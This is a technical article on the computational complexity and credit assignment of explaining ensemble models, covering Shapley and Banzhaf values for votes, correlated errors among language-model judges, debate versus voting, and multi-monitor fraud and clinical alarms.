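| Task | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the minimum change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
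| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

A proposed solution to an NP problem is quick to check but may be slow to find. In a coNP problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but showing that none exists may be slow. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. #P problems involve counting solutions. In the Σ₂ᴾ problems here, the analyst searches for a set of inputs, and testing each candidate set is itself a coNP problem. Bassan and colleagues credit earlier work by Ordyniak and colleagues with the results on checking a reason and finding the minimum change for majority votes of trees.

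A majority vote can be hard to explain exactly even when every model in it is trivial to explain. Suppose a rule answers yes if at least one of n conditions holds, where each condition is a simple combination such as "employed and no unpaid bills". A vote of 2n − 1 models can reproduce this rule. Each of n models tests one condition, and the other n − 1 always vote yes. If any condition holds, there are at least n yes votes, which is a majority. If none holds, there are only n − 1. The vote is therefore yes for every possible input exactly when the conditions cover every possible case, and checking whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem.

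Counting completions is already hard for one linear model, so that row of the table shows no difference between one model and a vote of several. But Bassan and colleagues show that when the weights are small whole numbers, counts and Shapley values are tractable for one linear model and still hard for a vote.

Much of this difficulty comes from the threshold. Without it, an analyst can average the trees' Shapley values, so an exact attribution for 500 trees takes only about 500 times as much work as for one.

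### Which simplifications help

Bassan and colleagues prove that checking a sufficient reason is hard even with two linear models, so using fewer models helps very little. Suppose four yes-or-no inputs add 4, 7, 9 and 15 points when they are yes. Model A votes yes if the total is below 20, model B votes yes if it is above 20, and a tie counts as yes. The system then answers yes unless the total is exactly 20, so yes is guaranteed only if no combination of the numbers adds up to 20. Here 4 + 7 + 9 does, so yes is not guaranteed. This is easy to check with four numbers, but in general it is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. An alarm that sounds when either of two detectors fires uses the same tie rule. The rule is not essential, because adding a third model that always votes yes has the same effect under an ordinary majority.

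This result depends on weights with many digits. Suppose two scorecards each give up to 100 points for each of 40 yes-or-no answers. The answers can be combined in about a trillion ways, but they produce at most about 16 million pairs of totals, and a program can build the list of reachable pairs one answer at a time. Many real scorecards are therefore easier to explain than the theorem implies.

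Making the models smaller does not make the problem easier either. In the construction with n conditions, the problem stays hard even when each condition mentions only three inputs, so explaining a vote of many tiny models is as hard as explaining a vote of large ones. Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models, not from their size.

Reducing the number of trees does make an exact explanation easier to compute. The system's decision depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and a program can check them all if k is small. Five trees with 32 leaves each give about 34 million combinations, while twenty trees with 8 leaves each have the same total number of leaves but give about 10¹⁸. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

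The smallest sufficient reason is an exception, because finding it is hard even for one tree. When the number of trees is fixed, though, an analyst can find, in polynomial time, a sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped. It may be longer than the smallest one, but it is still correct.

The paper also suggests that limiting the leaves per tree allows efficient explanations of "arbitrarily large ensembles". This is true for trees of any depth, but not for any number of trees, because mᵏ still grows exponentially with the number of trees, k. The paper's own result on tiny models also shows that keeping each model small does not make explanations efficient in general.

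These limits also apply to systems that mix different types of model. Any vote that includes two linear models is at least as hard to explain as those two models combined, whatever the other members are. The same is true when a learned final model combines the outputs, if that model can act as a majority vote.

### Neural networks and language models

Bassan and colleagues find that explaining a vote of neural networks is in the same complexity class as explaining one network, because the vote can be turned into a single larger network that makes the same decisions. To build it, one places the networks side by side, extends the shorter ones with layers that pass values through unchanged, and adds a final layer that combines the outputs.

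The published proof adds up the networks' raw scores, which can give a different result from a majority vote. For example, scores of 10, −1 and −1 add up to a yes, although two of the three networks vote no. Adding two units to each network turns its score into a vote when the inputs are yes or no, so the proof's conclusion still holds.

Even without a gap, exact explanations of the merged network are hard to compute, because all the explanations in the table are already hard to compute for a single network. The merged network is also larger, so a method whose running time grows exponentially with size will be much slower on it.

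The proof covers simple feed-forward networks, but the same reasoning should apply to language models that vote, if each gives one fixed answer to the same prompt of limited length. Voting would then add no new kind of difficulty, and explaining even one model exactly would already be infeasible. The argument does not cover agents that search the web or query a database, because those tools are not part of any network that could be merged.

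### What the results assume

All these hardness claims depend on unproved assumptions. If P = NP, every NP-complete and coNP-complete task in the table has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, none of the NP-complete, coNP-complete or #P-hard tasks has a polynomial-time algorithm. The claim that finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for a vote of trees than for one tree needs a stronger assumption, that NP differs from Σ₂ᴾ.

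The results on small numbers of trees use another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Under this assumption, no algorithm can decide in time F(k) · nᶜ whether a network of n points contains k points that are all linked to one another. Here c is a constant and F is any computable function. The assumption also implies that most exact explanations of k trees cannot be computed in time of that form, so even a small number of trees can be slow to explain if the trees are very large.

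None of these results needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in its number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for n variables. Any bound on explanations whose only support is ETH has lapsed. One example would be a claim that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of trees, if its proof relied on the old ETH bound for finding linked points.

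ETH also implied FPT ≠ W[1], so the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] has lost one argument in its favour, but it has not been refuted. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) uses it to recover several bounds that once relied on ETH.

The refutation hardly changes what an analyst can compute. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, the new exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and three-quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out only larger savings. Applied to the vote construction above, that hypothesis implies that no algorithm can check sufficient reasons for every vote of small trees in time 2^(L^0.99), where L is the length of the system's description.

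### When outputs cannot identify the stage

Even unlimited computing time does not help if the observations do not contain the answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) studies pipelines with k stages, each of which retrieves documents and then writes a claim. It examines how to tell which claims came from the documents and which came from the model's memory, with a citation added afterwards.

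Guo constructs a pipeline with two generators at every stage. One uses the retrieved documents, and the other works from memory without seeing them. The pipeline uses the memory generator with probability ε, and both generators produce the same distribution of claims. Inputs and outputs then give no clue as to which generator ran. The chance of getting at least one stage wrong is at least

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

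If ε is 0.1, this is 19% for two stages, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

The theorem gives this number as a lower bound on the average share of wrong links, but its proof only bounds the chance of at least one error, which is a weaker result. In the ten-stage example, a method that always answers "from the documents" makes at least one mistake in 65% of runs but is wrong about only 10% of stages on average. That 10% average is the same for a pipeline of any length.

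The construction is also adversarial, because it requires identical output distributions at every stage, so the documents never change what a stage is likely to write. In many real pipelines they do, so removing a document gives evidence of its influence. Guo acknowledges that real pipelines may allow much better attribution. The theorem is also stated to cover methods that can inspect weights and internal activations, but the proof only sketches this part. In the construction, a log of each stage's prompt would settle the attribution, because the memory generator never receives the documents. The result is therefore a good reason to record what enters every stage, but it is only weak evidence that attribution fails in pipelines that keep such records.

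Similarly, someone who sees only a low score for answer quality cannot tell which stage to repair. Guo used 500 questions to test a common automatic score for whether an answer is faithful to its documents. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when Guo replaced the top document, and to 0.74 when a weaker model wrote the answers.

### Choosing a method

Exact calculation is practical when there are few players. Five components have only 32 subsets, so an analyst can run them all, with repeats if the outputs vary at random. Exact calculation is also practical for trees whose scores are averaged, for decisions by a handful of trees, and for dividing credit among voters, where only the vote totals matter.

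Sampling works well for larger problems where the answer is an average. Computing exact Shapley values for 20 retrieved passages requires about a million runs of the system. Sampling 1,000 random orders of the passages takes about 21,000 runs, and the standard error of each value is at most about 0.016 if every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. The analyst should report the standard error with the values.

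Sampling cannot prove that the inputs guarantee the decision, however. If 10,000 random completions all keep the decision, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of completions reverse it. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single exception among 2⁶⁰ completions, as could happen with the two linear models above. The analyst can therefore say only that these inputs "almost always" lead to the decision under the distribution the analyst sampled from.

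If a regulator or a contract requires a guarantee, the analyst needs a method built for the type of model. For decision trees combined by voting, the analyst can translate the models into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample and can prove that none exists. Solvers often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case, but they may run out of time, which leaves it unknown whether a counterexample exists. For pipelines, some methods pass attributions back from stage to stage, which is faster than testing every subset but usually only approximate. If no method can give a guarantee in time, a designer who needs one has to change the system, for example by using fewer trees.

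## Dividing credit for a vote among the models that cast it

When models vote, an analyst can often divide the credit for the decision exactly and with little computation. The analyst needs only the votes and the rule for ties, and doesn't have to inspect the models or run them again. The calculation has five steps.

1. Fix the decision: one case and one label. If the models also vote on reasons, each proposition needs its own calculation, because majorities on linked propositions can contradict one another.
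2. Choose the value function: agreement with the correct label, or with the label that the system chose.
3. Choose the index, which should be the Shapley value if the shares must add up.
4. Compute the values.
5. Check for duplicates, meaning entries that are copies of one model or that make the same mistakes so often that they act like copies.

The choice in step 2 matters whenever the system is wrong. Suppose five classifiers vote 3–2 for the wrong label. If the value function measures correctness, the two correct votes have Shapley values of 2/5 each and the three wrong votes have −4/15 each, which add up to 0 because the system was wrong. If it measures support for the chosen label, the three votes for that label have 7/15 each and the other two have −1/5 each, which add up to 1. The second set of values explains why the system gave this answer.

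### A 3–2 vote worked through

In October 2026 Sarpe and colleagues published exact formulas for votes with random tie-breaking. Let n₊ be the number of right votes, n₋ the number of wrong votes and n the total. With two labels, the Banzhaf values are

$$\beta_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{2^n}\left(\binom{n}{n_-}+1\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{1}{2^n}\left(\binom{n}{n_+}-1\right)$$

where the bracketed pair counts the ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number.

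The formulas can be this short because a single vote rarely changes the result. A classifier that joins a group changes the result only if the two labels are tied, in which case its label wins, or if its label is one vote behind, in which case the labels tie. Either change moves the value by 1/2. The one exception is a correct vote that joins an empty group, which moves the value from 0 to 1.

For the Shapley value, imagine the classifiers joining in random order. Let T(a, b) be the probability that a classifier joins at a moment when its vote matters in this way, if a classifiers (itself included) vote as it does and b vote the other way. Then

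$$\phi_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{T(n_+, n_-)}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{T(n_-, n_+)}{2}$$

$$T(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h \ge 1}\left[\frac{\binom{a-1}{h}\binom{b}{h}}{\binom{n-1}{2h}} + \frac{\binom{a-1}{h-1}\binom{b}{h}}{\binom{n-1}{2h-1}}\right]$$

The sum leaves out any term whose numerator is 0. The published formula arranges the terms differently but gives the same values.

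Suppose five classifiers vote, three right and two wrong, and a group of them scores 1 if its majority is right, 1/2 if it ties, and 0 if its majority is wrong or it has no members. The Shapley value is the average change in score when a classifier joins, taken over all possible joining orders. A right classifier joins first in 1/5 of the orders and adds 1. In another 8/15, it joins when the vote is tied or the right label is one vote behind, and adds 1/2. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/5 + 4/15 = 7/15. A wrong classifier lowers the score by 1/2 in 2/5 of the orders and doesn't change it in the rest, so its value is −1/5. The five values add up to 3 × 7/15 − 2 × 1/5 = 1, the score of the full group. The Banzhaf values are 11/32 for each right classifier and −9/32 for each wrong one, and they add up to only 15/32.

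These numbers depend on the value given to the empty group. Sarpe and colleagues set it to 0 "for technical purposes", but a system with no votes could equally well toss a coin and be right half the time. If the empty group is worth 1/2, the Shapley values become 11/30 and −3/10. Across all the models, they then add up to 1/2, the improvement over a coin toss.

With more than two labels, a wrong vote does less damage if the other wrong votes are for different labels. Suppose five classifiers vote on a picture of a cat, and their votes are "cat", "cat", "dog", "fox" and "owl". The system correctly answers "cat" with only two votes. Each "cat" vote has a Shapley value of about 0.62, and each of the others about −0.08, compared with −0.20 for a wrong vote in the 3–2 case.

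Within one unweighted vote, classifiers that choose the same label always get the same value. An applicant who knows that the vote was 3–2 and that model A was on the winning side therefore learns nothing more from being told that model A contributed 7/15. The indices become informative when models have different weights, or when an analyst averages the indices over many decisions.

### When no single vote could have changed the result

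In a 5–0 vote, removing any one classifier or reversing its vote doesn't change the outcome. Each classifier still has a Shapley value of 1/5, because whichever joins first adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Each has a Banzhaf value of 1/16, because it adds something to only one of the 16 groups it could join, the empty one.

| | Right vote, 3–2 | Wrong vote, 3–2 | Any vote, 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
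| Loss when only this vote is removed | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 7/15 | −1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf value | 11/32 | −9/32 | 1/16 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last row uses the earlier formula, 1/(k + 1), which Chockler and Halpern proposed in *Responsibility and Blame* to describe an election won 11–0, in which no voter was pivotal. Their definition tests each vote under a contingency, a hypothetical change in the other votes. If five of the other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and the vote being tested would have been decisive. Each of the eleven voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The degree is 1 for each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election and 1/501 for each voter in a 1001–0 election.

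These degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. They show how far a voter was from being decisive, which is useful to someone contesting a decision because it indicates how many models would have to change their votes to reverse the outcome.

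The definition also handles models that run in order. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. If a causal model contains only the two throws, both count as causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Likewise, if a fast classifier blocks a request before a slower one runs, the slower one has no responsibility for the block, even if it would have reached the same verdict. An analyst can see this only if the system's log records which model acted.

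Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For a voting system, blame would presumably depend on what the operator knew, or should have known, about a faulty classifier before using it. Neither measure covers moral responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out because it also depends on intentions and available alternatives.

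### Weight and power

Many systems give some models more votes than others, but these weights don't necessarily show how much each model influences the result. The best-known example comes from politics. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because every other country had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's single vote could never change whether a proposal passed.

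Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no power, despite holding 6% of the votes.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 15.0% |
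| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% |

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the usual account leaves out a second rule. Decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal also needed the approval of four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could complete their majority. That single case gives it a Shapley value of 1/60. The paper also finds that if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first vote among themselves and then cast their five votes as a block, each has a value of 1/10, so Luxembourg gains and its two partners lose.

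The same arithmetic applies to six models with these weights and a threshold of 12. A report that the sixth model supplied 6% of the vote would be true, but that model could never affect a decision. An analyst can find such a model by listing all 64 possible groups of models. Having some models vote among themselves first would change every model's power, even if the weights stayed the same.

### Ranking models by their average share

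Engineers average these values over many cases to decide which models to keep. The averages depend on what the value function assumes about absent models. In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) study systems that average the classifiers' probabilities and compare the result with a threshold. When they evaluate a smaller group, they still divide by the size of the full ensemble, so an absent classifier counts as giving no support to the correct label.

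In a 3–2 vote with a threshold of one half, Rozemberczki and Sarkar's method gives each right classifier 1/3 and each wrong one 0, because all three right votes are needed to reach the threshold. Sarpe and colleagues remove an absent classifier from the vote entirely, which gives each right classifier 7/15 and each wrong one −1/5. The choice of method should depend on what the real system does when a model fails to respond. Sarpe and colleagues' method fits a system that counts only the remaining votes, while Rozemberczki and Sarkar's fits one that treats a missing vote as a vote against.

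Their version gives no classifier credit when the ensemble as a whole is wrong, so they add a second game for those cases, in which classifiers earn credit for supporting the wrong label. They applied both games to 1,000 small neural networks with between 8 and 128 hidden neurons. The larger networks tended to have higher values in both games, so they had more influence on both correct decisions and mistakes. A high value for correct decisions therefore doesn't prove that a model is reliable. The values did help expose sabotage. When the researchers mixed random noise into the outputs of 10 of the 20 trees in an ensemble, the average value of those trees fell considerably, even with little noise.

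The evidence is mixed on whether power indices beat simpler methods for removing weak models. Rozemberczki and Sarkar built smaller ensembles from a forest of 50 trees by adding trees in order of their approximate Shapley values. This did better than the competing selection methods on two of three datasets. Sarpe and colleagues tested 22 ways of phrasing a prompt for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each phrasing cast one vote on what a picture showed. They ranked the phrasings on half of the images and tested the top-ranked ones on the other half.

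| Best accuracy (number of prompts kept) | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by Banzhaf value | Ranked by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% (14) | 64.9% (10) | 64.9% (8) |
| ImageNet-A | 30.8% (4) | 30.7% (5) | 30.8% (5) |
| Oxford Pets | 87.2% (3) | 87.1% (3) | 87.1% (3) |

The three rankings differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, less than the variation between random splits of the data. An engineer who only wants a smaller ensemble can therefore start by ranking the models by accuracy.

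The indices are more useful for finding models whose value depends on the others. On CIFAR-100, the phrasing "A cropped photo of a …" ranked 4th by accuracy but 15th by Banzhaf value, while "A photo of a … in its natural environment" ranked 18th by accuracy but 6th by Banzhaf value. The first phrasing's Banzhaf value was −0.00003, so it is safer to conclude that it added nothing, although Sarpe and colleagues take the negative value as a sign that it harms the ensemble.

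Exact values also matter for rankings because the models' values are often close together. For a forest of 50 trees on one large dataset, Sarpe and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 2,500 random groups per tree. The largest error was about 0.006, yet the ranking had almost no correlation with the exact one. Computing the exact values with their formulas took less than a second. With seven labels and 150 classifiers, the exact computation took about four minutes, or 77 seconds with an improved algorithm.

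### Entering the same model twice

Suppose someone enters one of the three right classifiers in the 3–2 vote a second time, making the vote 4–2. The copy adds no information about the case, but it lowers the Shapley value of each right vote from 0.467 to 0.325. The duplicated classifier's two votes together now have 0.65, while the other two right classifiers have 0.325 each.

Part of this increase is real, because the copied model now has two votes. The analyst can measure that part by treating the copies as one player with two votes, which has a Shapley value of 7/12, or 0.583. The rise from 0.467 to 0.583 comes from the extra vote, and the remaining rise to 0.65 comes only from counting one model as two players.

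| Shapley value | One entry (3–2) | Two entries, counted as one player | Two entries, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied model, in total | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Each other right model | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| Each wrong model | −0.200 | −0.125 | −0.150 |

Switching to Banzhaf values doesn't solve the problem. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying cannot increase a player's total Banzhaf value, but only for games in which copies add nothing and each player's contribution shrinks as the group grows. Copies of a dataset may meet those conditions, but a copied model casts another vote, so the theorem does not apply. Copying the model raises its total Banzhaf value from 0.344 to 0.50.

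Duplicates also make counterfactual tests misleading. In the 4–2 vote, reversing any one of the four majority entries produces a tie. But changing the copied model's vote would reverse both of its entries and make the result 2–4. A test that changes one entry at a time will therefore not show that the copied model can overturn the decision alone.

Splitting a model into several players can change its share of the credit, even when the total number of votes stays fixed. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies players who split their weight among several identities. If a decision needs both model A and model B, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the operator lists A as two modules that are both needed, the three players get 1/3 each and A's total rises to 2/3, although the system works exactly as before. *Worst-case Bounds on Power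 vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) finds that splitting cannot raise the large players' combined Shapley value above twice their share of the weight. When payment or blame depends on the shares, someone other than the models' suppliers should decide what counts as one player.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

Separate models that behave like copies are harder to notice than exact copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%.

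Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Supplier names are therefore a poor test for duplicates. A better test is to measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, using cases with known answers.

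Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

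Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once. If that happens on a fraction β of cases, a vote can be right on at most 1 − β of them, because it can only output an answer that some model gave. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was about 95%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models put β at only 2.1% to 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

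Pairwise figures can mislead because they leave out what happens in larger groups. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all cases, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. This is consistent with two very different systems:

- On a quarter of the cases all three are wrong, and on each remaining quarter a different model is wrong alone. A majority vote is right 75% of the time.
- On a quarter of the cases none is wrong, and on each remaining quarter a different pair is wrong. A majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

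In the second system, the models never all fail together, so Chen's ceiling is 100%, but the vote does much worse. An analyst can therefore use the ceiling only to show that a vote will not help, and has to test the vote itself to find out how reliable it is.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often have several language models judge another model's output and take the majority verdict. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

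Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and r̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

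$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so "two votes" summarizes the correlation and doesn't mean that two of the judges could replace the panel.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Shapley values would give each judge 1/9 of the credit for a unanimous verdict, which a reader could easily mistake for nine independent confirmations. An explanation of a panel's verdict should therefore include how often verdicts with the same vote split have been right on cases with known answers.

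Some of these errors may have arisen because the sentences were often ambiguous, so a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of people. But Kohli found a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, on a test of preferences between two responses where the correct answers were fixed in advance.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the judges came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The exception did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority on another. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The uncertainty range for that gain was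 0.1 to 2.6 points, and Kohli tried nine such removals, so this is weak evidence against that model.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on nearly every test.

| | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Preferences between two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |

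*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time.

Panels can still be useful when a developer has too few cases with known answers to tell which judge is best. The fair comparison is then with an average judge, and on the first set of sentence pairs the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. A developer who has enough such cases to identify the best judge should consider using it alone, which also makes the explanation simpler because there is no credit to divide.

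Agreement between models from different companies is generally weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The sample is small and, according to the paper, some of the questions may be faulty.

### Voting after a debate

Some systems let the models read one another's answers and revise their own before the final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with an immediate vote, using five copies of one small model on seven sets of questions.

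| Average accuracy | One model alone | Immediate majority vote | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Most of the improvement over a single model therefore came from voting. Debate did better on some sets, such as the professional medicine questions for the Qwen model.

Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent adds one to an answer's count whenever it sees that answer. Suppose every agent starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that each gives the right answer 60% of the time. If an agent then reads five answers, three will be right on average, which brings its counts to 9 and 6 and leaves its chance of answering correctly at 60%. In this model, debate therefore doesn't change, on average,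 how likely the agents are to be right.

The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. Debate can help if right answers come with more convincing reasons. Choi and colleagues improved their results by giving right answers more influence. Their main experiments also used copies of the same model, which can gain little from one another's answers. This fits the finding in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that discussion helped only when the models came from different families.

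Other experiments in 2026 were less encouraging. In *SLMJury*, every form of debate was 0.69 to 3.29 points less accurate than the strongest participating judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) grouped one person with two model judges, one primed with a well-grounded view and the other with a mistaken one. Watching a debate raised the well-grounded model's accuracy from 84% to 99%. After the three judges deliberated, its accuracy was no longer significantly different from its level before the debate.

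Debate also makes credit harder to assign. Suppose two of five agents start with the right answer, and one of them persuades two others, so that the final vote is 4–1. Each right vote has a Shapley value of 0.275, so the persuader gets the same credit as the two agents it persuaded. An explanation should at least report the votes before and after the discussion, which here would show that the system changed from a wrong answer (2–3) to a right one. To credit the persuader, the analyst has to treat the agents' messages as players and rerun the discussion without them.

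## Explaining alarms and routing choices made by several classifiers

An alarm that combines several monitors is often harder to explain than a vote. Monitors usually produce scores, and a program may compare each score with a threshold, average the scores, or use one monitor's output to determine whether another runs.

Suppose three monitors each score a payment from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud. One bank raises an alarm if any score is above 0.8, and another raises one if the average is above 0.4.

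| Scores | Any above 0.8 | Average above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | alarm | no alarm (average 0.37) |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no alarm | alarm (average 0.50) |

When the monitors score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, monitor 1's reason fully explains the first bank's alarm. The second bank raises no alarm, which may puzzle anyone who sees the 0.9. Its alarm requires a total above 1.2, and these scores add up to 1.1. Even a score of 1 from monitor 1 would only bring the total to 1.2, so a change in monitor 1's score alone could not have triggered the alarm. A score above 0.2 from either of the other two monitors would have triggered it.

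The second bank raises an alarm when the three scores are all 0.5, although no monitor would raise one alone at the 0.8 threshold. Separate explanations would each correctly report a moderate score, and a customer reading them would wonder why the bank stopped the payment. The correct explanation is that the three scores together passed the limit. If any one of them had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, the bank would not have raised the alarm.

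### What each rule requires

| Rule | To explain an alarm, give | To explain silence, give |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor fires | each monitor that fired, with its reason | every monitor's score and threshold |
| All monitors fire | every monitor's reason | each monitor that stayed below its threshold |
| k of n fire | which fired, and how far the count exceeded k | how many more had to fire |
| Highest score | the monitor with the highest score, and any others above the threshold | the highest score and its distance from the threshold |
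| Average score | all scores, weights and the threshold | the same, and which low scores held the average down |
| Cascade | the stage that decided, and its threshold | the stage that closed the case, and the stages that never ran |

Under an any rule, the number of monitors that fired affects how likely the alarm is to be correct. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,309 people with symptoms who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Both tests were positive in 71 people, 8 of whom had cancer (11%). Exactly one was positive in 115 people, 1 of whom had cancer (0.9%). An any rule gives all 186 people the same positive result. An all rule flags only the 71, but it misses two of the ten cancers, while the any rule misses one. With so few cancers, these percentages are rough.

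The same trade-off appears in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. A rule that flagged a speaker only when both of its classifiers did had the highest precision (93% of the speakers it flagged were members of the public). A rule that flagged a speaker when either of its classifiers did had the highest recall, finding 85% of the members of the public. The two rules used different pairs of classifiers, which may account for part of the difference.

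When more than k monitors fire under a k-of-n rule, removing any single one would not change the result, so naming one monitor as the cause would be misleading.

If all monitors share one threshold, a rule that uses the highest score raises the same alarms as a rule that requires any one monitor to raise an alarm. Some moderation systems apply a similar rule to labels by choosing the most severe one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) combines three votes on each social media post, and if any vote is for an unsafe label, the post gets the most severe unsafe label among the votes. A post can therefore get a label that received only one of the three votes. If the other two votes were for milder unsafe labels, the severe vote explains the label but not the decision to flag the post, because the system would have flagged it without that vote.

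Hospitals in England use a score, NEWS2, that combines a sum with an "any" rule. It gives points for six measurements, such as pulse and temperature. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response when the total is 5 or more, and for an urgent response from ward staff when any single measurement scores 3. Five slightly abnormal measurements can therefore trigger an alarm together, even if none would alone. A patient with one 3 and no other points has a total of 3. NICE's *Evaluating risk*, part of the sepsis guidance for England, treats that total as low risk but asks for a high-priority review because the points all come from one measurement.

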